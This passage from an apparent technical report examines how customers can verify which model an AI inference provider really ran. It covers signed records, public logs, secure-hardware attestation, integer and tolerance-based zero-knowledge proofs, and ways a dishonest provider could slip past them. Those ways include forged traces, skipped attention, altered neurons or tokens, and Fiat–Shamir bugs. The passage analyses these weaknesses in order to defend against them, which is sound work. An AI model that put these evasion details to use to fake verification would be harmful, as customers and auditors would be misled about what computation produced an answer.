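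Even with fresh copies, the provider can recognise a record that an auditor shares with it. W3C's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* warns that this is always possible with SD-JWT. The provider already knows what the customer asked, so it learns only that the customer showed the record to somebody. That could still matter to an employee who reports their own company's misuse of a model.

BBS signatures avoid this kind of linking. Each time, the customer makes a new zero-knowledge proof of having a valid signature over the revealed fields, without showing the signature itself. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) explains that each proof reveals only the fields the customer chooses. It also proposes an extension for when one verifier needs to recognise repeat showings, such as when an auditor wants to count each complaint once.

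BBS signatures offer less privacy for inference records than for identity documents. An output hash identifies one answer, and an exact timestamp may too. Two auditors who both see the output hash can link their records, whatever signature scheme the provider used.

BBS is also less settled. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) is a draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a sister body of the IETF. In June 2026, IRTF records listed its tenth revision and no final publication. W3C's rules for using BBS with Verifiable Credentials are at the candidate stage, and W3C published a new draft of them on 7 April (W3C, 2026).

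Content credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Unlike the other formats, they are normally stored in the file they describe. They began with photos and video, and C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text in version 2.3. In a text file the record consists of invisible characters, so software that strips unusual characters would probably delete it. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes how to record prompts, seeds and settings.

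The C2PA specification permits limited redaction. Someone who uses a file in a new work can remove items from the old record, except the edit history and the hash that ties the record to its content. The labels of removed items stay visible. These records therefore suit published material better than confidential disputes.

| Format | Status | What it can hide | Can verifiers link two showings? |
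|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | W3C standard since May 2025 | Depends on the signature method | Depends on the signature method |
| SD-JWT | IETF Proposed Standard since November 2025 | Names and values of chosen fields, and the number of fields if the provider adds decoys | Yes, unless the customer uses a fresh copy each time |
| BBS | Draft | Every undisclosed field, and the signature | Only if the revealed fields identify the record |
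| C2PA 2.3 | Published in January 2026 and in use | Some items, but not their labels | Yes |

SD-JWT is probably the best choice for a provider that wants to start now, because it is a finished standard and needs only ordinary hashes and signatures. However, the provider would have to define the fields itself. AIR defines fields for inference but signs them as a single block, so a customer can't hide any of them without breaking the signature.

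### What a public log adds

A signature alone doesn't stop a provider from backdating a new record, or from signing a second version of an old record and denying that the first exists. A public append-only log makes both kinds of cheating visible.

The log is a Merkle tree that grows as new records arrive. Its operator regularly publishes the root, and anyone can save a copy. If the log stores only a hash of each record, the public can't read the contents.

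Suppose the log has four entries and a root of 19 on Monday. On Tuesday four more entries arrive, and the root over those four is 50. The root of the whole log becomes $H(19,50) = 60$. An auditor who saved 19 on Monday needs only 50 to check that Tuesday's log still contains Monday's entries. If the operator had altered one of Monday's entries so that their root became 20, the root of the whole log would be 77, which doesn't match the 60 the auditor computes from 19 and 50.

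The operator could show different roots to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Browsers already rely on logs of this kind to detect false website certificates, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends the same design for AI decisions. *Atlas* (2025) uses a log at an earlier stage, to record signed statements about how a company trained and modified a model, along with the correct hashes of the model's files.

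A log entry proves that a record existed by a certain date but, as Tsyrulnikov notes, not when the inference ran. If a customer supplies a random number to include in the record, only that customer can be sure the record is new, so an auditor checking it a year later has to rely on the log's date.

Dated entries also protect old records against advances in code-breaking. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today, but a forger still could not add a false record to a log root that the public had saved years earlier. W3C published a first draft of quantum-resistant methods for credentials on 16 June 2026, according to CADE's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials*.

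Missing records are harder to deal with, because a log can't reveal a record that the provider never submitted. Customers can solve this for their own requests by refusing any answer that comes without proof of a log entry. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a technical solution in which a small program in front of each service forwards no traffic until it has checked that the service at the other end uses the expected log. The program identifies the log by its public key.

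### Commit now, prove on request

Signed records work well when a provider proves only the answers that someone challenges, as long as it commits to the details of every answer before any challenge. Otherwise, a provider that had used a cheap model could wait for a complaint and then prepare evidence to fit the answer.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) works this way. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model. For each request, it saves the logits for each discrete choice, such as picking a token or an expert block, and sends the user a commitment to those logits with the answer. If an auditor selects that request, the provider must prove how the saved logits compare with the committed model's.

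The provider has to keep everything a later check will need. A rerun against an activation digest requires the weights, the hidden prompt, the seed and the version of the serving software, and a random opening requires the entire trace. Somebody also has to keep the exact request and answer, because nobody can recover text from a hash.

Storage costs differ greatly between methods. The table shows the cost of storing records for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The trace is for Llama-2-7B, with its size taken from Anchuri and colleagues.

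| What the provider keeps | Size per answer | Size for a million answers | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | 1 KB | 1 GB | $0.02 |
| TOPLOC digests | 8 KB | 8 GB | $0.16 |
| IMMACULATE's saved logits | 1 MB | 1 TB | $20 |
| Full traces | 3.1 GB | 3.1 PB | $63,000 |

A provider could therefore keep signed records and digests for years at almost no cost, but full traces for only minutes or hours. IMMACULATE's saved logits fall between the two, and the provider can delete them once the period for requesting an audit ends. Song avoids long storage by copying the necessary data while the model runs and making the proof in the background soon afterwards.

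The weights take up little space by comparison. A model with 400 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 200 GB, and one copy is enough for every answer the model gave. Keeping old serving software working may be harder than storing the weights.

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete data. Fett and colleagues advise everyone involved to keep signed data no longer than necessary, because a thief can prove to others that stolen data is genuine. They advise issuers not to keep it at all after sending it, except for legal audits. A provider could follow this advice by leaving the text, record and salts with the customer and keeping only the log entry, the digest and its own secrets, but a customer who lost the text could then no longer complain about it.

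Ordinary logs are less useful than signed records in a dispute. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log model requests unless the customer turns logging on, according to noze, and the log doesn't prove which weights produced the answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues that a company controls both its server logs and the system that could alter them.

### A signature doesn't make a statement true

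The main objection to signed records, which Song raises, is that the company under suspicion writes them. A provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model can write the expensive model's commitment in the record.

Tsyrulnikov accepts this point and sorts AIR's fields by how a verifier could confirm them. If we sort the seven-field record the same way, a customer can check three fields and has to take the other four on trust. The customer can recompute the request and output hashes from the text and compare the time with a clock. A model commitment that matches the published one shows only that the provider copied it correctly. The customer can't check the settings or the hidden prompt, and the activation digest is useful only to someone with the weights.

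Signing still changes the provider's incentives. A company that lies in a signed record creates lasting evidence of what it claimed, and a former employee, a leaked document or a court order could later expose the lie. Without the record, a customer would have to prove both what the company claimed and that the claim was false. But signing deters a provider only if it thinks the truth might come out, and an engineer who lowers a model's precision may not expect anyone to notice.

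### Letting an attested machine sign

Secure hardware offers a way to make the record more than the provider's word. The idea is to have software that the provider can't secretly change produce and sign the record:

1. A processor with a protected mode hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The software creates a signing key inside the protected memory, where the machine's owner can't read it.
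3. The processor signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the matching public key. The processor's own key has a certificate from the chip maker or, with Amazon's Nitro system, from the cloud company.
4. The software runs the model and signs a record for each answer.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and uses the public key in the attestation to check the record.

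If a provider changes the software to write false records, the measurement changes too, and the verifier rejects the attestation. The customer now has to trust the chip maker instead of relying only on the provider's honesty. Somebody also has to inspect the approved software and confirm it loads the right weights, because software that writes false records can also produce a valid attestation.

Signed records with selective disclosure can work for a closed model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* uses a reference manifest that lists measurements for the approved model, scoring rules and prompt. A third party with the manifest, the signed record and the chip maker's certificates can check that the machine loaded the approved versions, without seeing them itself. It can also check that nobody altered the application or the result. The third party still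 has to trust whoever approved the manifest.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes extending the attestation to everything that affects the answer after the model computes its scores. The provider would commit to its filters, sampling settings and any code that steers the model's activations, and log every change.

Not every hardware signature provides this protection. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes records signed by a TPM, a small security chip found in many computers. Each record contains the time, the level of quantisation, and hashes of the query, response and weights. But a TPM will sign whatever text the computer's software gives it, so the signature supports the record only if the verifier also checks the TPM's measurements of that software.

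AIR receipts leave another gap because they cover only the main processor, while graphics cards do most of the computation. Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone to present a receipt as evidence about the graphics card. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the attested software starts the model only after confirming that the card is genuine and in its protected mode. The measured software also includes the expected hashes of the model's files.

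An attestation is also normally made when the machine starts. It shows that an approved program holds the signing key, but not when a particular inference ran, so the verifier needs a fresh random number or a log entry.

### Services that already issue records

Phala, a company that hosts models on secure hardware, provides a signed receipt for each response. Phala's *Signature*, a page of its technical documentation, tells customers to check it as follows:

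1. Download a fresh attestation report.
2. Confirm that the receipt refers to the set of keys in that report.
3. Find the key that signed the receipt in the report and verify the signature.
4. Hash the exact bytes sent and received, and compare the results with the hashes in the receipt.
5. Confirm that the service verified the server behind it.

Phala signs each receipt as a whole, so a customer must show an auditor every field to have it checked. NanoGPT, which sells access to many models through one API, offers a similar receipt for requests that run on secure hardware. NEAR AI runs open and custom models on protected Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards, and says it offers verification for every request.

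Records could be particularly useful with resellers, where Zhang and colleagues found many substitutions. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a closing record for inference bought through a gateway. The customer checks that the signing key came from an accepted attestation and that the record refers to the original request. The customer also checks the bill and the hash and length of the answer. A gateway can't reuse a record from one request to cover another.

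The large closed providers use similar hardware to protect secrets rather than to issue records. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small program that decrypts the weights and the customer's data. A separate server gives it the keys only after checking its measurements. Anthropic called the design an early sketch. Most of the serving software would run outside the protected program, so a record signed by that program could cover only what passes through it.

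According to noze, Google describes a system that serves models on its own TPU chips and checks each machine against internal reference values before giving it credentials. The check is useful for Google's own security, but to repeat it, a customer would need those values or an outsider who had them. The system also qualifies Song's objection that attestation doesn't extend to TPUs.

### Physical attacks on the signing keys

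In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection with fairly cheap equipment. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted traffic, and recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge a convincing attestation for software that never ran.

These attacks matter especially here because the provider is the suspect and may own the servers. Secure hardware mainly protects a customer's data from other software on the machine and from remote attackers. According to noze, Nvidia does not claim that its H100 cards protect against sophisticated physical attacks. AIR has no way to revoke compromised machines, and Tsyrulnikov states that a hardware flaw would void AIR's guarantees about where an inference ran.

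A provider can reduce the risk by renting servers in another company's data centre, where the provider's staff can't touch the hardware. Forging an attestation would then require a break-in or help from the data centre's operator. The verifier also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a machine in that building, because otherwise someone could sign an equally convincing report with a key stolen from a similar processor elsewhere.

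## Can a proof match the arithmetic that providers really run?

Activation digests, random openings and full proofs must all account for floating-point rounding, which varies between honest runs and doesn't fit the whole-number arithmetic of most proof systems.

Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with the mismatch. A provider can prove an integer version of the model, make its floating-point serving exactly repeatable, or use a proof that allows for small differences.

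### A sum that depends on its order

Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can represent only even numbers. Consider the sum 256 + 1 + 1:

- From left to right, 256 + 1 is 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258. The chip rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- Starting with the two ones, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

Both runs followed the rules of the format. Whole-number arithmetic gives 258 in any order.

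The sums in a language model have thousands of terms. A graphics card splits each sum into pieces, computes the pieces in parallel and then adds the partial sums. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests sharing the card, so the same prompt can produce different rounding at busy and quiet times. Keeping partial sums in 32 bits makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

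A tiny numerical difference can change the answer when two tokens have almost the same score. If "cat" scores 5.01 and "dog" 5.00 in one run, and the scores swap in another, greedy decoding picks a different word and the rest of the answer continues from there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from the observation that answers vary even at temperature 0, where chance should play no part.

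### Proving an integer version

FlashProve's developers tested how well its integer model matches ordinary serving by scoring 192 stored replies from floating-point inference. Ticong reports that no reply matched the integer model's top token at every position. The developers didn't run full cryptographic verification on these replies.

According to *Sable*, FlashProve's integer model picked a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent and occurred at the lower rate, the probability that a 100-token reply matched throughout would be $0.932^{100}$, or about 0.09%. Random sampling would add more mismatches. A proof that required every token to match would therefore fail for nearly every answer of ordinary length, even when the provider was honest.

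For such replies, FlashProve has a looser scoring rule that accepts tokens other than the top one, within limits the verifier can inspect. A hypothetical rule might accept any token whose logit is within 1 of the highest. If the integer model gives "Paris" a logit of 8.0, "Lyon" 7.4 and "Rome" 5.0, the reply may continue with "Paris" or "Lyon" but not "Rome".

A proof under this rule guarantees that every checked token scores well in the committed model, given the text before it, but not that the committed model wrote the text. "Lyon" would also pass if a smaller model had chosen it, or if the provider had picked it because it preferred that answer. Tighter limits would exclude more substitutes but also reject more replies from honest providers.

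### Serving the integer version itself

The mismatch disappears if customers receive their answers from the integer version. Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai designed Sable for this arrangement.

Sable is "bit-exact" relative to its own integer model. The design fixes a whole-number rule for every step, including rounding, softmax and the choice of tokens, so each input has exactly one correct output. The proof shows that the committed integer model produced the stated answer, down to the last bit. It does not show that the original 16-bit model would have given the same answer.

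Proof systems work with remainders, so a false calculation with whole numbers can pass as correct. With remainders after division by 17, a provider could claim that $5 \times 4 = 3$, since 20 leaves a remainder of 3. Sable takes remainders after division by a prime of about $2^{31}$, and the sums in a transformer come close to that size. For example, adding $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers can give $2^{29}$. The proof therefore limits the size of every intermediate value, which rules out false results that are correct only as remainders.

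*Sable* gives these times for one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card:

| Model | Text proved | Proving time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 48 |

Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Sable's own integer serving engine. That ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, which uses a standard floating-point engine as its baseline. At public GPU prices, a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove, or about $16 per million tokens. Each proof is 106 to 477 MiB and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on a single processor core.

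A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops. Under FlashProve, a provider can cut a reply short and the proof will still verify. Sable also covers random sampling, with a seed derived from a number the customer supplies.

Using integer arithmetic loses some accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's top token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of that increase came from storing two of the inputs to attention in 8 bits. For both Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

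Losses of that size would probably be acceptable for many uses, since customers already buy quantised models. A provider must also replace its serving software with an integer engine and sell the integer model as the product, which is a harder requirement to meet. If it sells the floating-point model but proves the integer one, the mismatches return.

### Making ordinary serving repeatable

A provider can also keep floating-point arithmetic but fix the order of every sum. This usually means rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics card, so that they add a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests share the card.

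The reported overhead of deterministic software has fallen. Thinking Machines' first kernels of this kind, in 2025, reduced throughput by about 20%. By August 2026, Thinking Machines and the Chinese company DeepSeek were both using deterministic software in production training runs. DeepSeek described the overhead as minimal, and Thinking Machines put it at 5%. Both companies control their own software and hardware, so the overhead could be higher for a provider with several types of chip.

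Getting identical results on different chips takes more computing time. Verde, a 2025 system for refereed delegation, uses a library that fixes the order of operations so that independent servers can produce identical results. Song reports that it slows 32-bit inference on a single graphics card by 58% to 98%. A faster option may be to let the order vary but record how the software grouped the requests and which kernels it used, so that someone can replay the run.

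Repeatable serving is most useful to a verifier who has the weights, because the verifier can rerun the model and compare hashes without setting a threshold. Repeatable serving would also remove the harmless rounding differences that break the random-path protocol and mislead a referee.

It doesn't make a zero-knowledge proof easy to compute, though. Sumcheck is efficient for whole-number matrix products, which need at most one rounding at the end of each sum. A floating-point sum rounds after every addition, so an exact proof would have to account for each rounding in order. Customers of a closed model would still need either an integer version of the model or a tolerance for rounding differences.

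### Checking the native run within a tolerance

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, proves facts about the floating-point run that produced the answer. It works in four steps:

1. While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step.
2. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to these records.
3. The Fiat–Shamir method selects some operations at random. Operations that cost more to compute are more likely to be selected.
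4. For each selected operation, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, and shows that the recorded output is close enough.

Every check starts from the inputs the real run used, so rounding errors from earlier layers don't build up. The proof also hides the records and the weights.

A fixed percentage threshold for "close enough" would reject honest work. For example, the exact value of 100.2 − 99.3 is 0.9. In bfloat16, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so the chip stores the terms as 100 and 99.5 and gets 0.5, a 44% error from rounding alone.

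FlashProve-Next instead bases the bound on the size of the terms. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 1/256 of its size, so the bound here is $(100.2 + 99.3)/256 = 0.78$, and the error of 0.4 is within it. In the full system, each type of operation has its own formula, and the provider commits in advance to the formulas that fit its chips and software. A public cap stops the provider from choosing very loose ones.

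### How many samples are enough

Let $\sigma$ be the smallest share of the computation, measured by compute, that must be bad for the guarantee to apply. If at least that share is bad, each random sample misses the bad part with probability at most $1-\sigma$, and $k$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-\sigma)^k$. A provider that makes $Q$ attempts, each with a new random challenge, escapes detection at least once with probability at most $Q(1-\sigma)^k$.

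Song sets $Q = 2^{64}$ and allows a total error of $2^{-40}$. Half of that error is for other failures, such as a break in the commitment, which leaves $2^{-41}$ for unlucky samples. When half the computation may be bad, the condition is

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-k} \le 2^{-41}, \quad\text{so}\quad k \ge 64 + 41 = 105$$

For other thresholds, $k$ is $105 \ln 2 \,/\, {-\ln(1-\sigma)}$, rounded up. The system samples from three pools: input processing, the computation for generated tokens, and the choice of each token. The table uses the same threshold for all three.

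| Share that may be bad | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

A computer-checked proof confirms these counts. If an outsider supplies the random challenge after the provider has committed, Song assumes only $2^{30}$ attempts and accepts an error of $2^{-20}$. These settings require 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

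The separate pools prevent a provider from hiding bad work among good. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generating the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If there were only one pool, a provider could generate the entire answer with a model that needs less compute and stay far below the threshold.

Song acknowledges that the 50% threshold allows just under half of the work in each pool to be bad without breaking the guarantee. In practice, the samples would often catch a much smaller share. If 10% of the work in a pool is bad, 105 samples miss all of it about once in 64,000 attempts. But with repeated attempts, bad work would eventually go undetected, so the formal guarantee has to start at a much higher share.

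The threshold is well suited to catching the cheats that save the most money. Switching the whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every operation wrong. When Song tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, the quantised matrix products, which made up 68% of the computation, were all outside their bounds.

### What honest runs showed

Tolerances are useful only if honest runs stay within them. Song first checked 392,928 blocks of computation from two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found none outside its bound. The largest error reached 99.4% of the limit, but storing a result in bfloat16 can use up nearly the whole allowance by design.

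Further tests covered five models on a newer Nvidia card, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an 8-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They checked about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and expert layers and 1.96 million rows of other operations, again with no false rejections.

This is good evidence, but it isn't enough to establish Song's target of at most one failed proof in about a million honest answers. Even if all 1.85 million blocks had been independent, zero failures would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly one in 600,000 blocks. At that rate, a proof with 210 computation samples could still fail about once in 3,000 answers. Song therefore relies on a theorem that honest runs always pass, provided that every kernel meets its stated error bound. Failed proofs reduce reliability and can also leak information about hidden activations.

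Kernels don't always meet the bound. By default, PyTorch lets some matrix products keep partial sums in 16 bits. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 rows tested in two types of operation on Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the bound, some by a factor of 31. The provider has to turn the setting off and compute the final scores in 32 bits, which reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. FlashProve-Next also requires its own method of drawing tokens, which reduced throughput by another 3.8% to 7.2% in a test on the same model. So providers can keep floating-point arithmetic but have to make some changes to their serving software.

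Recording the activations slows serving too. An early version cut throughput by 53% to 85%. A later one, tested on Qwen3-4B, cut it by 1% to 13%, and only one of six settings met Song's target of 3% or less.

### Proving times and unfinished parts

The complete system has run only on small models:

| Model | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
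| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer, and the second took about 100 times as long. The second proof also ran on a faster card and took fewer samples, so the better proof system explains only part of the speedup. The Qwen3-4B run had six samples, which is enough to test the software but far too few for the guarantee.

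FlashProve has already handled a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve-Next proves only a few hundred sampled operations, which should eventually give it an advantage, but the measured times don't show one yet.

Song lists several parts as open:

- The newer version has no complete proof that it is zero-knowledge, and part of its soundness analysis is also unfinished.
- Nobody has produced a full proof for a closed model with 30 billion weights or more.
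- The newer prover needs about 100 GiB of memory for a model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 21 GiB for the first version.
- The rounding bounds don't yet cover linear attention, a faster form of attention that some recent models use. Song also hasn't tested them on Google's TPUs or on sums split across several machines.
- The system can't yet hide which type of architecture a model uses.

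### Savings that fit inside the tolerance

A provider can skip some computation without detection if doing so changes the output less than honest rounding does. For example, if one earlier word has 99.9% of the attention weight and 1,000 other words share the remaining 0.1%, skipping those 1,000 words might change an output near 1 by 0.001. Storing that output in bfloat16 can change it by 0.002, so a verifier that accepts rounding errors of that size must also accept the shortcut.

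Song measured how much a provider could save this way on Qwen3-4B. The test dropped the least important words as long as the output changed by no more than half the permitted error. The last column applies when the software also records the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by, which adds one number per attention calculation.

| Length of text | Computation saved | Saved if the software records the softmax total |
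|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 tokens | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 tokens | 52–55% | 33–37% |

These are upper limits, because the test knew the true attention weights before deciding what to skip. A provider would have to estimate them with little computation, and nobody has measured how well that would work. Song excludes this kind of saving from the guarantee and recommends that each provider publish the figures for its model. Customers who send short questions have little to lose, but a provider could skip much more of the work on long documents.

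TOPLOC's narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit inference is a related problem. The margin is probably narrow because rounding differences from all the earlier layers have combined by the final layer. A threshold loose enough to accept 16-bit inference on a different chip comes close to accepting 8-bit inference too.

Checking individual operations separates the two much better. When Song simulated 8-bit weights in Qwen3-0.6B, the typical worst errors were 55 to 312 times the permitted bound. For the same change, a check at layer boundaries flagged only 3.3% of the computation. Strict error bounds for a whole layer were useless because each operation multiplies the uncertainty from the one before. For one model, the bound was about $10^{87}$ times the size of the layer's own contribution. Checking individual operations requires the software to record about seven times as much data.

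The choice of token needs a tolerance too. With 16-bit scores, Song estimates that rounding could shift the weights used to draw a token by 8% to 24% at temperature 1, which would let a provider choose between close alternatives. With 32-bit scores, the figure falls to about 0.25%. Making this choice gives the provider some influence over the answer, though it saves no computation.

### What would settle the matter

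The most useful test would apply the methods to the same commercial-size model. Researchers could collect thousands of answers from normal serving on several types of chip, then count how many each method can prove. An opposing team would also need to look for ways to reduce computation and still pass verification.

We lack evidence of how well integer models perform on long programming and reasoning tasks, where one changed token can change the rest of the answer. We also lack comparisons of their speed with that of an ordinary serving engine. If an integer version is as good and as fast as the model customers now use, providers can serve it, and the proof won't need a numerical tolerance.

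FlashProve-Next should be tested on a full set of 315 samples, using a model with at least tens of billions of weights, and almost no proofs of honest answers should fail. The opposing team should have to predict which attention work it can skip, as a real provider would. If the team can save only a few per cent, the tolerance is good enough to deter cost-cutting. If it can save a third on long documents, customers who rely on long documents should ask for an exact integer proof.

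## Can a dishonest provider still pass the check?

Every design lets some dishonest answers through, even when the published model commitment is correct. A cheat's chance of passing depends largely on the provider's goal. A provider trying to save money has to skip computation on many requests, which leaves a lot of evidence, but one that wants to change what an answer says can run the committed model in full and then alter a few words or numbers, leaving very little.

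### Text that a cheaper model wrote

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect that a cheaper model wrote an answer if the provider then runs the text through the large model. The provider makes the digest during that run, so a verifier's rerun matches it no matter which model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such digests proof of "reconstructability" rather than generation.

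The digest does make this cheat less profitable. Processing a finished text costs roughly a fifth to a third as much as generating it. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, the provider spends 30% to 43% of what an honest provider would spend on each answer, compared with 10% without digests.

Activation digests also miss some accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. Digests would probably have matched throughout, because the bug affected the choice of tokens, not the activations.

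Token-DiFR closes most of this gap by checking whether the large model, with the agreed seed, would have picked each token. More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs, so a 300-token answer should have fewer than six mismatches on average. If a cheaper model's text matched the large model's choices at 80% of positions, an answer of that length would have about 60 mismatches. Token-DiFR could also detect a 4-bit copy of the right model at that length, even though the copy behaves much more like the original.

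A provider could draft text with a small model and avoid the mismatches by replacing every token that the large model would not have chosen. But this is speculative decoding, a legitimate way to speed up the large model. Song accepts text drafted by a small model if every final token obeys the committed sampling rule, because the customer has then received what the large model would have written.

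The check on token choices also has limits. Where an honest rerun disagrees with the original, usually only two or three tokens are plausible, but a provider could still pick the one it prefers. Because Token-DiFR caps and averages its scores, altering one word in a long answer barely changes the result. Karvonen and colleagues describe other scoring formulas that give more weight to rare, large gaps, but these bring only modest gains.

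### A single altered neuron

The random-path protocol is much weaker against a provider that starts from the real model's trace and breaks the committed rules at only one neuron.

In the small network used earlier to explain the protocol, the committed model gives D = 3, E = 4, F = 2 and G = 7, so the answer is G. Suppose the provider reports D = 9 and computes the last layer correctly from that value. F becomes $2 \times 9 - 4 = 14$ and G becomes $9 + 4 = 13$, so the answer changes to F. Only D was computed incorrectly, and half of all paths go through E instead, so the verifier finds nothing wrong on those paths.

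Real layers are much wider. If a path is equally likely to pass through any of the $N$ neurons in a layer, it catches one altered neuron with probability $1/N$. With $k$ independent paths, the probability is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^k$$

For a layer of 4,096 neurons, checking one path catches the change 0.024% of the time, and checking 1,000 paths catches it about 22% of the time. The verifier would need to check about 18,900 paths to catch it 99% of the time. Checking 1,000 paths would take about 12 seconds at the speed Anchuri and colleagues measured for one path, and the provider would have to send more than a gigabyte of weights.

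This forgery doesn't save the provider money, since it has to compute the real trace first. The forgery matters if the provider wants to change an answer, for example to favour an advertiser.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether someone could forge a convincing trace. They assumed that the attacker knows the committed model completely, and tried three approaches:

- Gradient descent starts with a trace that leads to a substitute model's output and adjusts its numbers step by step to fit the committed weights.
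- Inverse transforms work backwards from the desired output to find activations that would produce it.
- The token-swap test uses no substitute model. It exchanges the scores of two tokens so that a different one wins.

All the forged traces deviated measurably from the committed rules. The smallest deviation in the token-swap test was 0.031, so the verifier would detect that forgery only if its rounding tolerance were below 0.031.

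Three failed attacks don't rule out a better one. For a classifier with two possible outputs, Anchuri and colleagues say their guarantee extends to arbitrary cheating, because the provider can only flip the answer. A language model gives an attacker many more ways to change the output, and the path test is very unlikely to detect some of them. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

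### Small changes to a sampled proof

FlashProve-Next also samples the computation. Song's guarantee for it explicitly excludes small changes to the text by a provider that has already run the full computation.

If a provider changes one token in a 500-token answer, the standard 105 samples of token choices all miss the change about 81% of the time. If it changes five tokens, the samples miss all five about 35% of the time. One token can be the word "not", so these proofs offer little protection for the exact wording of an answer.

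Song also excludes cheats designed specifically to get past the proof system's checks. Song estimates that one such cheat could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. A set of 105 samples would miss that 4% about 1.4% of the time, which is too often for a guarantee that allows for repeated attempts. Song considers such cheats exotic, but a provider could save a lot of money with this one. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers, and somebody should do so before customers rely on the system.

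### Errors in the code of full proofs

A full proof that checks every token under a strict scoring rule detects even a single altered neuron or word. The chance that the mathematics fails is negligible, so a dishonest provider would be more likely to pass by exploiting a mistake in the software.

FlashProve's developers used Lean to produce computer-checked proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security reports that Lean also guarantees that the slow reference verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. People still have to read the Lean statements to check that they match the paper's description, and the developers provide an interactive visualiser to help.

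The fast C++ verifier has no formal guarantee. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but a dishonest provider would send a proof designed to make the two disagree. According to Ticong, Anthropic's Claude model helped optimise the verification software. A customer could use the fast verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for disputed answers.

The prover hasn't been formally verified either, but this matters less for catching dishonest providers. A dishonest provider can write its own prover, and a correct verifier rejects a false proof whatever software produced it. An error in the official prover is more likely to hurt an honest provider, by preventing it from proving a true answer or leaking secret information.

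*Sable* lists a machine-checked proof of its protocol as future work. Song has checked parts of FlashProve-Next in Lean, with 696 definitions and theorems. In a set of tests, the software detected all 14 kinds of cheating. Song also labels each claim in the paper by whether it rests on a Lean proof, a written proof, a measurement or an assumption.

### Flaws in earlier proof systems

In the Fiat–Shamir method, the hash that produces the challenge has to cover everything the provider claims. Programmers of several proof systems have mistakenly left a value out, which can let the provider learn the challenge first and choose that value afterwards. In the earlier matrix example, if the hash didn't cover the claimed product, the provider could learn the random vector and then choose a false product to fit it.

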